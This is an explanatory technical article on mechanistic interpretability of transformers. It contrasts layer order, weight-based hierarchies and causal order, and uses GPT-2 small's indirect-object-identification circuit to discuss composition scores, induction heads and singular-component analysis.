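# Weight-based hierarchy and causal order in language model circuits

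## Three kinds of order in a transformer circuit

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in current large language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, component by component, what a trained network computes, often by looking for circuits. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the interactions between them as edges, and defines a circuit as a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour.

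Some components in a circuit use the output of others, and researchers can identify these dependencies in two ways. They can inspect the weights, the numbers set during training, to see whether one component writes to directions that another reads from. They can also run the model on a text, change one component's activation (the value it computes on that text), and see what else changes. Researchers use "upstream" and "downstream" for both kinds of finding, and also for the order in which layers run, such as layer 3 before layer 8. A claim about order in a circuit is hard to judge unless it is clear which of the three meanings applies.

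### Components and notation

Most work on circuits uses the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token, plus an embedding of the position in models such as GPT-2. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying the vector by a weight matrix, then writes to it by adding its result back in. The stream does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there for every later layer unless something in between cancels it.

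Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. Two weight products describe a head. The QK matrix, W_QK, determines where the head attends. The score for a destination position i and a source position j is x_i^T W_QK x_j up to a constant, where x_i and x_j are the stream vectors at the two positions. A softmax turns the scores for each destination into attention weights A_ij that sum to one. The OV matrix, W_OV, determines what the head copies, and the head's output at position i is the sum over j of A_ij W_OV x_j. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used for many of the results on circuits, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64. Both products are therefore 768-by-768 matrices of rank at most 64, so one head can easily write to directions that another does not read from.

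An earlier head can change a later head's query, keys or values. The later head computes its query at the destination position and its keys at the source positions, and a change to either alters where it attends. A change to the values alters the content it moves but leaves its attention pattern the same.

After the attention heads, each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on every position separately. It applies a linear map, a nonlinear function, and a second linear map back into the stream. Elhage and colleagues could follow attention heads by multiplying matrices, but the nonlinear function prevents this for MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each read, is a smaller problem. Most of it can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the scaling factor depends on the input, so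 the strengths of paths through different layers are not easy to compare.

The usual notation for a head is "layer.head", with both numbers counted from zero. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, 8.6 is the seventh head of the ninth layer.

### Layer order, weight hierarchy, causal order

Layer order is the order in which the architecture allows components to influence one another, so it is the same for every text and every set of weights. It is only a partial order, because the twelve heads in each layer run in parallel.

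A weight hierarchy is an ordering of components into upstream and downstream that someone infers from weights alone. Its raw material is the virtual weight: multiply the matrix with which an earlier component writes by the matrix with which a later one reads, and the product is the direct linear connection between them, however many layers lie in between. Composition scores reduce that product to a single normalised number for each pair of heads. The calculation needs no text at all and is fast. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored every permitted connection in GPT-2 small in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. (This is Richard Wang, a different person from the Kevin Wang who led the 2022 paper.)

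Causal order is the order an experimenter finds by changing one component's activation on specified inputs and recording which other activations change. The definition includes the inputs because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, patching (overwriting an activation with its value from another run) does not support conclusions about behaviour outside the prompts tested.

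A weight hierarchy also leaves out position. The QK and OV matrices act on the contents of the stream vectors, but the attention pattern, which determines what information moves from one token to another, is recomputed on every run. Two heads can have closely matched weights and still pass no information on a given text, because the second never attends to the token where the first writes. Causal order is an order among heads at particular positions, so Wang and colleagues define each unit of their circuit as a head at a token position.

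### What the architecture guarantees

The vector that reaches a layer is exactly the sum of the embeddings and the outputs of the components before that layer, so a component outside that sum cannot affect the layer. Only attention moves information between positions, and in models that generate text, it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. Within one forward pass, a component can therefore affect only later layers, at its own position or later positions. The exception is that an attention head can also affect the MLP in its own layer if attention comes first, as it does in GPT-2. In designs that compute attention and the MLP in parallel from the same input, the head cannot affect that MLP.

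The guarantee covers a single pass through distinct layers. It needs restating for models that loop over the same layers, and for generation over several tokens, where the output of the last layer returns as input to the first.

Patching cannot reveal an effect of a later layer on an earlier one within a forward pass. Overwriting the activation of head 8.6 leaves layers 0 to 7 unchanged, because the model has already computed them. The path-patching procedure of Wang and colleagues, which confines a change to the connection from one chosen component to another, also recomputes the graph in layer order. If an experiment appeared to show such an effect, the likely cause would be a bug in the code.

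The weights alone do not determine which heads can influence which. One can multiply the writing matrix of head 8.6 by the reading matrix of head 5.5, but the result describes no possible influence, because layer 8 comes after layer 5. Wang (2026) avoids this by scoring only the pairs that the architecture permits. A weight hierarchy and a patching experiment may agree that 5.5 is upstream of 8.6, but both methods get that direction from the layer order, so their agreement on it is not evidence for the weights.

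GPT-2 small's architecture permits 9,504 connections between heads in different layers (66 pairs of layers, with 144 head pairs each), or 28,512 if queries, keys and values count separately. Inferences from the weights can be wrong about which of these connections exist, how strong they are and on which inputs they operate. They can also be wrong about how many connections follow one another in the computation that produces an answer.

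### The running example: indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced the task that researchers have used most often to compare such claims. A prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names: "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A model can solve the task by collecting the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

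GPT-2 small does this well. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 on average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7%. The gap probably comes from the scoring, since it is easier for the right name to beat the wrong name than to beat every other token. The same paper gives three reasons why this 2022 task on a 2019 model is still in use: the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier findings are available for comparison. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) calls the task a standard benchmark for circuit analysis.

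The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads. The main ones, with the positions they take in the example sentence, are these:

| Role | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | values of the inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | second "John" | "and" | values of the inhibition heads |
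| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | the output |

The duplicate-token and induction heads detect, by different means, that "John" has occurred before. The inhibition heads carry that information to the end of the sentence and steer the movers away from the first "John". The movers copy whichever name they attend to, in this case "Mary". When Wang and colleagues replaced the inhibition heads' contribution to the movers' queries with values from prompts about unrelated names, the movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". The inhibition heads therefore come before the movers in causal order. They influence the movers mostly through the position of the first "John" and less through the name itself. Reversing the position information shifted the logit difference more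 than twice as much as reversing the identity of the name.

Thirteen heads remain. Three (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) resemble the duplicate-token or induction heads but have less distinct attention patterns. Two, 10.7 and 11.10, make the right answer less likely. The other eight are backup movers, which do little until someone disables the regular movers.

The layer numbers and role names do not transfer reliably to other models. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads acting directly on the output attend to neither name. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports movers in layers 14 and 15 of a deeper model. It also reports heads in layer 15 that it labels inhibitors because they attend to the repeated name and directly lower its score. The inhibition heads of GPT-2 small instead act through the movers' queries, so they occupy a different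 place in the causal order despite having nearly the same label.

### What "the weights show the order" may mean

The claim that head 3.0 is upstream of head 8.6 according to the weights means at least that the two are connected, in the sense that the product of their matrices is larger than expected by chance. Weights alone can establish this, but many connections pass the test. In GPT-2 small, 47% of the scores between heads, averaged over the three inputs, are significantly higher than random orientations of the same matrices would give. Wang (2026) needed a stricter test, which compared each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind, to reduce 28,512 connections to 1,051.

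A stronger reading is that the model uses the connection on real text. Wang says explicitly that the map shows potential connectivity, not whether coupled pairs communicate on any given input. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) starts from the same limitation. Its score for a link between two pieces of weight matrix multiplies the alignment of their weights by a measure of how much both pieces are active on the same data. This score recovers links from 3.0 and 5.5 into 8.6, which agree with the 2022 circuit but depend on activations as well as weights.

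The lack of activity data matters more in some cases than in others. Wang found that, on ordinary text, pairs of neurons with closely aligned weights have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Strong links are therefore often active, although correlation cannot distinguish direct influence from a shared input. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compared weight links between features (learned directions in activation space) with a circuit that a tracing tool produced for the prompt "The team completed all". Two of the strong weight links also appeared in the traced circuit. For one feature, however, the tokens with the strongest weight links were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to what the feature does.

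The claim may also be that the model uses the connection for this behaviour, here the choice of "Mary" over "John". A live connection can serve another purpose. Wang and colleagues found that on these prompts the inhibition heads use the output of 5.5, an induction head, as a pointer to the first "John". A reader of the weights would reasonably expect 5.5 to be copying, because induction heads are known for continuing a repeated sequence by copying the token that came next the first time. A head's contribution is just as hard to predict from its resemblance to other heads. Four of the backup movers behave much like the regular movers but contribute little in the intact model. When the researchers knocked out all three regular movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

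Finally, someone may mean that one step has to finish before the next can do its part. Layer numbers can easily suggest such a sequence, as with heads 3.0 and 5.5. Head 3.0 is two layers below 5.5, both act at the second "John", and the architecture allows what 3.0 writes there to reach 5.5 through its query. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that influence the induction heads' queries at that position and found no significant effect. On these prompts the two heads are parallel routes into the inhibition heads, so sorting the circuit's heads by layer would wrongly put them in series.

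The longest chain in the table has four steps: a previous-token head, an induction head, an inhibition head and a mover head. This counts only attention steps. The experiments behind it treat a connection as direct even if it passes through MLPs, and knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task. So the behaviour's causal depth, meaning the number of dependent steps, may well be greater than four.

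## Reading a hierarchy from weights with composition scores

A weight hierarchy starts from composition scores, which measure how well an earlier head (the writer) matches a later head (the reader). Elhage and colleagues defined three of these scores, one each for the reader's queries, keys and values.

### Query, key and value composition

The first two cases come from the attention score x_i^T W_QK,r x_j, where r marks the reader. Each stream vector is a sum, x_i = a_i + W_OV,w u_i, where W_OV,w u_i is the writer's contribution and a_i is everything else in the stream. The vector u_i is the attention-weighted average of the vectors that the writer read for position i.

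Multiplying out gives four terms, one of which does not involve the writer. In the K-composition term, a_i^T W_QK,r W_OV,w u_j, the writer's contribution enters through the reader's key. In the Q-composition term, (W_OV,w u_i)^T W_QK,r a_j, it enters through the query. In the remaining term, it enters through both. Wang proves that the normalised size of this last term cannot exceed either the Q- or the K-composition score, so it needs no separate score.

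In V-composition, the writer's output affects the content that the reader moves. The reader's output is a weighted sum of W_OV,r x_j, so the writer's input contributes to it through the product W_OV,r W_OV,w. For fixed attention patterns, the pair acts like a single "virtual attention head" with attention pattern A_r A_w and OV matrix W_OV,r W_OV,w. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a single head in this way because the writer's contribution passes through the reader's softmax.

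| Type | Score | What changes in the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | ‖W_QK,r^T W_OV,w‖ / (‖W_QK,r‖ ‖W_OV,w‖) | where it attends, through the query |
| K-composition | ‖W_QK,r W_OV,w‖ / (‖W_QK,r‖ ‖W_OV,w‖) | where it attends, through the key |
| V-composition | ‖W_OV,r W_OV,w‖ / (‖W_OV,r‖ ‖W_OV,w‖) | what it moves |

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the input to a matrix is random noise of equal strength in every direction, the squared norm is the average squared length of the output. The numerator is therefore the typical size of what gets through both matrices when the writer's input favours no direction. Real inputs favour some directions, which the score doesn't account for.

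Dividing by the two norms removes the overall scale of the weights and keeps the score between 0 and 1. The score is 0 when the reader's matrix gives zero for everything the writer can add. It reaches 1 only if both matrices have rank one and their directions coincide, so scores between heads are far below 1. If two heads each have 64 equally strong directions, and the writer's directions match the reader's perfectly, their score is the square root of 1/64, or 0.125.

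The forum post *formalizing composition* describes a different denominator, proposed by Nick Turner and Jack Strand, which pairs the strongest directions of one matrix with the strongest of the other. The two matched heads would then score 1. The disadvantage is that the new score's chance level depends on how each head's strength is spread over its directions, whereas the original score has the same chance level for every pair.

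Although the writer's output enters only through the key weights, the formula for K-composition uses the whole QK matrix because a direction in the key affects attention only if some query matches it. A score based on the key weights alone would fully count directions that no query matches.

### The chance level

Even unrelated matrices overlap somewhat, so a composition score means little without a baseline. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes, while Wang derives the baseline exactly.

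Let R be the reader's matrix and W the writer's, with G = R^T R and H = W W^T. The squared score is then C² = tr(GH) / (tr(G) tr(H)), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Rotating the writer's output directions at random replaces H with QHQ^T, where Q is a random rotation. The average of QHQ^T over all rotations is the same in every direction, so it is a multiple of the identity matrix. Rotation leaves the trace unchanged, so the multiple is tr(H)/d, where d is the width of the stream. The expected squared score is therefore exactly 1/d, regardless of the strengths of the individual directions.

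The chance level is the square root of 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. It is about 0.036 for GPT-2 small (d = 768) and about 0.016 for Pythia-6.9B (d = 4,096). Raw scores from models of different widths are therefore not comparable.

The scatter of scores around the chance level depends on the two heads. For heads the scatter is small, so a modest excess can be highly significant. Wang plots the scores from random rotations for one pair in GPT-2 small, with 4.7 as writer and 8.10 as reader. The trained score lies 15.7 standard deviations above chance, and on the same scale a score of zero would lie 36 below. The trained score must therefore be about 0.043, only a fifth above chance.

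Many pairs also score below chance. In GPT-2 small, 34% of pairs for K-composition, 27% for Q-composition and 65% for V-composition score at least two standard deviations below chance, compared with only about 2% in a randomly initialised model of the same shape. In Pythia-160m, 61% of K-composition pairs were already above chance after 1,000 training steps and none were below. The low scores appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000. Training thus moves some heads' reading directions away from other heads' writing directions. Wang leaves open why this happens most often in V-composition.

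### Induction heads in a two-layer model

The first use of the scores is still the best known. Elhage and colleagues studied a model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The weight hierarchy in such a model can have only two levels, so the open question is which first-layer heads feed which second-layer heads, and through which input.

In the diagram Elhage and colleagues originally published, the only significant composition was K-composition from one first-layer head to a few second-layer heads. They then ran the model on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel and looked at the attention patterns. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token. The second-layer heads, which they named induction heads, often attended to an earlier copy of the token that was about to come next.

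Suppose "Dursley" is split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley", has appeared once, and the text has just reached "Durs" again. On the first occurrence, the previous-token head at "ley" attended to "Durs" and wrote information about it into the residual stream at "ley". The induction head computes its key for "ley" from that information, so the key represents "Durs". Its query at the second "Durs" also represents "Durs", so the two match and the head attends to "ley". Its OV matrix then copies "ley" to the output, which raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

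The induction head depends on the previous-token head. Without the previous-token head, the key at "ley" would contain information about "ley" alone, and the query for "Durs" would have nothing to match. A one-layer model can copy earlier tokens, but only according to fixed statistics about which tokens tend to follow which, whereas an induction head can use a pairing that first appears in the current text. On a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, the induction heads still attended to the correct positions.

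A large K-composition score does not establish this mechanism, because a norm ignores sign. Reversing the sign of every entry in the product W_QK,r W_OV,w would leave the score unchanged but make the head avoid matching tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied the product by the token embedding on both sides, which gives a table of how much each token in the query raises attention to each token in the key. For induction, a token should raise attention to itself. They summarized this property by the share of positive eigenvalues, and used the same measure to check whether the OV matrix copies tokens. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both.

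Choosing heads for a large norm does not favour positive eigenvalues, so the check was not circular. But the eigenvalues only summarise the matrix, and Elhage and colleagues note that a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still make some tokens less likely to be copied.

*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) measures the same pairing with two other scores. The first measures the strength of the diagonal of W_QK,r W_OV,w, which is closer to what induction requires than the size of the whole product. The second measures the alignment of the best-aligned pair of directions, one from each head's subspace, so it ignores how much the rest of the subspaces overlap.

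Composition scores measured during training give some further support. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked K-composition in another two-layer model, where two first-layer heads became previous-token heads and two second-layer heads became induction heads. In the later stages of training, the induction heads' K-composition scores with the other first-layer heads fell.

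In the original study, the weights indicated a connection between two heads, and attention patterns on text showed what each head was doing. Neither showed the effect of cutting the connection. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) tests this by separately ablating the pathway for each of the three types of composition, to find which ones a two-layer model relies on for the names task.

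Induction behaviour is also weak evidence for K-composition with a previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues point out that models that keep position embeddings in the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, can use a second algorithm, in which a head finds the position of an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the position after it.

### The correction

The published diagram was wrong. In a later comment, co-author Chris Olah traced the error to a bug in a library that the team had written to speed up products of low-rank matrices. Moving the last factor of a product to the front preserves the trace and the non-zero eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. The library made this move when computing the Frobenius norm too. For example, if A is a two-by-two matrix with a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere, and B has a 1 in its bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere,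 then AB has norm 1, while BA is zero.

The K-composition numerator should have been the norm of W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V, with the first two factors from the reader and the last two from the writer. The library instead computed the norm of W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T, or of W_V W_Q^T W_K W_O. Both products place the writer's value weights next to the reader's query weights, so they also depend on whether the two heads read from the same directions. A previous-token head and an induction head should do so, since one reads the identity of the previous token and the other that of the current token. The wrong product therefore responded strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

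The corrected diagram keeps the strong K-composition with the previous-token head but contains more composition than the first diagram did. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, which would let them match on more than one preceding token. The mechanism is the same, but the first diagram wrongly suggested that the model has a single significant writer and that most heads take no part in composition.

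A valid shortcut avoids large matrices by writing the squared norm as a trace and cyclically reordering the factors inside it. With X = W_K W_O, the squared numerator for K-composition is tr(X^T (W_Q W_Q^T) X (W_V W_V^T)), where X and both products in parentheses are only 64 by 64 for a GPT-2 head. Programmers can test such code by comparing its result with the full 768-by-768 product on a few pairs, which would have exposed the bug.

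*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* repeats the comparison on a public two-layer model, using its top two previous-token heads and top two induction heads. Both previous-token heads should feed the stronger induction head, but the composition score was large for only one of these pairs, and many unrelated pairs had fairly high scores. The paper's own measure, the projection kernel, was large for both pairs and small for all others. The kernel sums the squared cosines of the angles between the subspace one head writes to and the subspace the other reads from. It does not account for how strongly each head uses each direction.

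### From pairs to a graph, and from a graph to an order

In a deeper model, the scores define a graph in which each head is a node and an arrow runs from writer to reader wherever a score passes some threshold. The random baseline is too lenient for this purpose, so Wang measures how far each score lies from the median of scores with the same composition type and distance in layers, relative to the typical deviation from that median. A correction for multiple testing limits the expected share of false links to 5%. When Wang used the mean and standard deviation instead, the strongest scores inflated the estimated spread, and 61% of the links disappeared.

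The resulting graph links 717 pairs of heads, 326 of them through more than one type of composition. Heads in layers 0 and 1 mostly have outgoing arrows to many readers, and heads in the middle and later layers mostly have incoming ones. Linked heads are often far apart, with links between 6.4% of eligible pairs in neighbouring layers and 12.5% of pairs eleven layers apart. The graph agrees with the two-layer case for the induction heads, because the previous-token head 4.11 has the highest K-composition score into each of them.

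In the hierarchy, one head is upstream of another if a chain of arrows in the graph leads from the first to the second. The layer order rules out loops. Chains of arrows support weaker conclusions than single arrows because composition is not transitive. The middle head in a chain may read the first head's output from one direction but pass on to the third head only what it reads from another. Both scores can then be high even though nothing from the first head reaches the third by that route. For a chain of V-compositions, one can check for this by multiplying all three OV matrices, since their product would be zero. If the first link is K-composition, no such product exists, because the first head affects the third only by changing where the middle head attends.

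Chains also make the order less informative. The 717 links join 133 of the 144 heads, so each of these heads has about eleven partners on average, and following arrows for a few steps probably leads to a large part of the model. In many pairs, one head would then be upstream of the other through some chain, so it is more useful to name the direct link, its type and its score.

Wang also divided the graph into communities of densely linked heads. One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's main induction heads and two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9. Wang fixed the outputs of all 30 at their average values and measured how much the model still gained from seeing a block of random tokens a second time. The gain fell by 94.7%, compared with 2 or 3% for random groups of the same size. This is good evidence that heads grouped by their links work on the same thing, but it doesn't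 show their order, because Wang ignored the direction of the arrows when forming the communities and fixed all 30 heads at once.

The hierarchy also depends heavily on which score one uses. A graph uses only the top-ranked head pairs, and the composition score and the projection kernel rank these differently. Among pairs in GPT-2 small that are in the top 3% on either measure, the rank correlations between the two are −0.25 for queries, −0.11 for keys and 0.19 for values. Over all head pairs, the correlations are between 0.84 and 0.89.

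*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* draws the 20 strongest links of each type under both measures. Its projection-kernel diagram includes the query link from the inhibition head 8.10 to the name mover 9.6, as expected from the names circuit. In the composition-score diagram, 30 of the 46 heads have no known role in that circuit. This favours the projection kernel for the names task, though those heads may have roles in other behaviours. Even with the projection kernel, the value links were hard to interpret because only one of the 20 joined two heads with known roles.

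### Preparing the weights

Before computing any score, one should fold layer normalisation's mean subtraction and its learned gain for each coordinate into the query, key and value weights. Otherwise, a head may seem to read strongly from a coordinate that the gain reduces almost to nothing. All heads in a layer share the same gains, so the error can also distort comparisons between layers.

Wang also centres the writing matrices, which removes the part of each head's output that only shifts all coordinates equally. No reader receives that part, so keeping it would leave the score's numerator unchanged but increase the writer's norm in the denominator, making the connection look weaker. The score omits the remaining step, division by the standard deviation of the coordinates. That step rescales everything a reader receives at a given position by the same factor, so it does not change how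 writers rank for that reader.

In GPT-2, a head's QK matrix is the same at every distance between tokens. Many other models, including the Pythia family, use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. The attention score then contains W_Q^T R(i−j) W_K, where R(i−j) is a rotation set by the distance between the two tokens. The QK matrix therefore changes with distance, and Q- and K-composition scores can change with it, so computing them requires a decision about how to handle position. V-composition scores do not change, because the rotation does not affect the OV matrix.

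Multiplying the stored query and key weights gives the QK matrix for distance zero, where a token attends to itself. Wang's formulas contain no rotation, so the scores for the Pythia models appear to be for distance zero. Distance one is the relevant choice for a claim about a previous-token head. An induction head has to work at many distances, so it is better to compute its score over a range of distances and report how much it varies.

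The scores also cover only direct connections between heads. An MLP can read information from one set of directions and write it to another, so one head may still be upstream of another when their score is zero. A low score is therefore evidence only against a direct link. One can score an earlier head against the direction an MLP neuron reads from, and the neuron's writing direction against a later head. But the full path is not a product of matrices, and how much gets through the neuron depends on its total input on the given text.

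### Dependence on the choice of basis

The last difficulty is that the score can depend on the coordinates used to describe the residual stream. In a model without normalisation, we can change these coordinates to x' = Mx for any invertible matrix M. If we multiply everything that writes to the stream by M, and everything that reads from it by the inverse of M, the two changes cancel and the model computes exactly the same function, but the norms in the score can change.

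In a stream with two dimensions, a neuron that reads with weights (1, 1) and an earlier neuron that writes (1, 0) have a composition score of 0.71, because their product is 1 and their norms are √2 and 1. Multiplying the second coordinate of the stream by 10 changes the reader's weights to (1, 0.1), leaves the writer's at (1, 0), and raises the score to 0.995. Dividing it by 10 instead changes the reader's weights to (1, 10) and lowers the score to 0.10. The reader receives the same signal from the writer in all three cases. For attention heads, the numerator can change too, because the sides of the QK and OV matrices that don't meet in the product also use the stream's coordinates.

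Rotating the residual stream changes neither the model's function nor the composition score. A rotation preserves the length of every vector, so the norms of the matrices and of their product stay the same. Rotation also leaves the projection kernel unchanged. The kernel does not depend on the strength of a head's weights, but like the composition score, it changes when the stream is stretched, because stretching changes the angles between subspaces.

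Layer normalisation removes most of this freedom. It divides the centred stream vector by a quantity proportional to the vector's length, and stretching one direction changes that length more for some inputs than for others. No fixed adjustment of the weights can cancel this difference, so the stretched model generally computes a different function. Rotations of the centred vector preserve its length, so they can still be made without changing what the model computes once the gains are folded into the weights that read from the stream. Composition scores are therefore better defined in models with normalisation than in simplified models without it, provided they are computed from the folded weights.

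## Finding narrow channels that whole-matrix scores miss

A composition score reduces two whole matrices to a single number. A behaviour may depend on just one of the 64 directions that a GPT-2 head can write to, and if the head's other directions are stronger, that direction hardly affects the score.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and an early head, A, has the OV matrix diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. A later head, B, reads only the second coordinate, through the matrix diag(0, 1), and another later head, C, reads only the first, through diag(1, 0).

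A's matrix has a norm of √101, or about 10.05. Its product with C's matrix has norm 10, so the score from A to C is about 1.00. Its product with B's matrix has norm 1, so the score from A to B is about 0.10. Suppose A's input on the task is always (0, 1). A then writes (0, 1), and B receives all of it while C receives nothing. The link from A to C therefore scores ten times higher than the link from A to B, even though only the link to B carries the signal.

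One remedy is to split A's matrix into diag(10, 0) and diag(0, 1) and score each part separately. Each score then divides by the norm of that part alone, so the factor of 10 cancels.

| | A to B | A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-matrix score | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Score of the best part | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Signal received when A's input is (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Splitting the matrix reveals the link to B but leaves the link to C at 1.00. The three matrices do not contain the input, so no calculation on them alone could determine which link the task uses. On a task where A's input is (1, 0), the same weights would send everything to C and nothing to B.

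The projection kernel does not solve the problem either. It ignores strength, but it is still 1 for both pairs because A can write anywhere in the plane.

### Singular components

Singular value decomposition splits any matrix this way. It writes W as a sum of terms s_i u_i v_i^T, where the u_i are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the v_i. The singular values s_i are ordered from largest to smallest. In an OV matrix, component i measures how much of the input lies along v_i, multiplies that by s_i, and writes the result along u_i. In a QK matrix, component i pairs the query direction u_i with the key direction v_i and adds s_i (u_i·x)(v_i·y) to the attention score, where x is the stream vector at the destination and y is the one at the source.

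*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes an attention head as a gated channel. Information passes between two tokens when they match a query-key pair with a large singular value and the source token also lies along a strong input direction of the OV matrix.

The squared score of a whole matrix is a weighted average of the squared scores of its components: C² = Σ q_i C_i², where q_i is component i's share of the sum of squared singular values. This follows from a more general identity, proved by Wang, that also splits the reader's matrix into components. In the example above, the component that B reads has a share of 1/101, so it contributes almost nothing to the average.

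A whole-matrix score can miss a narrow channel even if all components are equally strong. Suppose a writer head and a reader head in GPT-2 each have 64 equally strong directions. One of the writer's directions lies entirely within the space that the reader reads from, and the other 63 overlap with that space only by chance. The matched component scores 0.125, about three and a half times the chance level of 0.036, but the whole matrix scores about 0.039, only 8% above chance.

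### Component scores in GPT-2 small

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested the idea on one connection of each type from the names circuit. The previous-token head 4.11 feeds the keys of the induction head 5.5, the duplicate-token head 3.0 feeds the values of the inhibition head 7.9, and the inhibition heads feed the queries of the name mover 9.9. Path patching had already shown that these heads interact.

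Whole-matrix scores were mostly noise, and the interacting heads did not reliably outscore random heads. Single components of the inhibition heads and of head 3.0 gave a much clearer signal. For the link from 8.6 to 9.9, component 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the mean of the head's components. (Components are numbered from zero in order of strength, so 8.6.2 is the third strongest in head 8.6.) Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant component, while 3.0 had two, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. On long sequences of random tokens with some duplicates inserted, these two components separated the duplicates from the other tokens quite well, as expected of a duplicate-token head.

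Five standard deviations is a large gap for a pair of heads chosen in advance, since the largest of 64 normally distributed values is typically about 2.4 above the mean. A search over the whole model needs a stricter test because some scores will be high by chance. GPT-2 small has 9,504 eligible head pairs, which give more than 600,000 component scores for each type of composition. If the search also splits the reader, each score is a cosine between two single directions, and there are many more of them. Wang calculates that among 623 million such cosines between random directions, the largest would typically be about 0.22, six times the chance level.

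### Removing a component, and keeping only one

Merullo and colleagues then edited the weights by setting one singular value of an inhibition head to zero and rebuilding the head's matrices. They ran the edited model on names prompts and measured the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. The score would be 1 if all of head 9.9's attention went to the right name.

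Removing the component with the highest composition score lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, depending on the head, except in head 7.3, where removing the dominant component alone had little effect. The reductions are small partly because each edit left the other three inhibition heads intact. They also do not isolate the direct link to head 9.9, because deleting a component removes its output from every later part of the model, including MLPs that could pass the signal on.

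A second test kept one component in each inhibition head and removed the rest. The average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when the components were chosen by composition score, and to 0.04 when they were each head's strongest, meaning the one with the largest singular value. A few components therefore account for a little under half of the effect, and choosing them by singular value alone would have selected the wrong ones.

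Each component writes along a single line, so the researchers could also replace a head's output with a chosen point on that line. They tested this on 200 prompts, half with the right name first and half with the repeated name first. Moving one way along the line of 8.10.1 made head 9.9 attend less to whichever name came first, and moving the other way made it attend less to the second, so the same setting helped on half of the prompts and hurt on the other half. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained nothing about the names, so this component conveys position, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues had found by patching. The composition score ignores sign, so it could not have shown which end of the line suppresses which name.

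These interventions change where head 9.9 attends, but that may not change the model's answer. Merullo and colleagues therefore patched the inhibition components between prompts that differed minimally. The preference for the right name fell by 97.5%, and the model switched to the other name in 35% of cases. In their comparison, these directions, which were taken from the weights, came fairly close to one that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for the task by gradient descent. That direction reduced the preference by 111.5% and made the model switch names in 45.1% of cases.

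The inhibition channel also matters outside the names task. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects and then a second list missing one of them, which the model had to supply. They set three inhibition components by hand according to the position of the missing object. This raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unedited model achieves with four. At around ten objects, the regions that represent different positions in the space of these three components became small and fragmented, which may partly explain why the model does badly on long lists.

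### From one component to a circuit

Merullo and colleagues next tested how much of the names circuit they could recover from the weights, starting from only component 7.9.6. They scored it against earlier heads that might write to it and later heads that might read from it. The plots were noisy when they used the whole matrix of 7.9, but many heads of the known circuit stood out when they used the component alone. They describe the result as almost the full circuit in one place and a large chunk of it in another. They judged this by eye and report no count of missed heads or false alarms.

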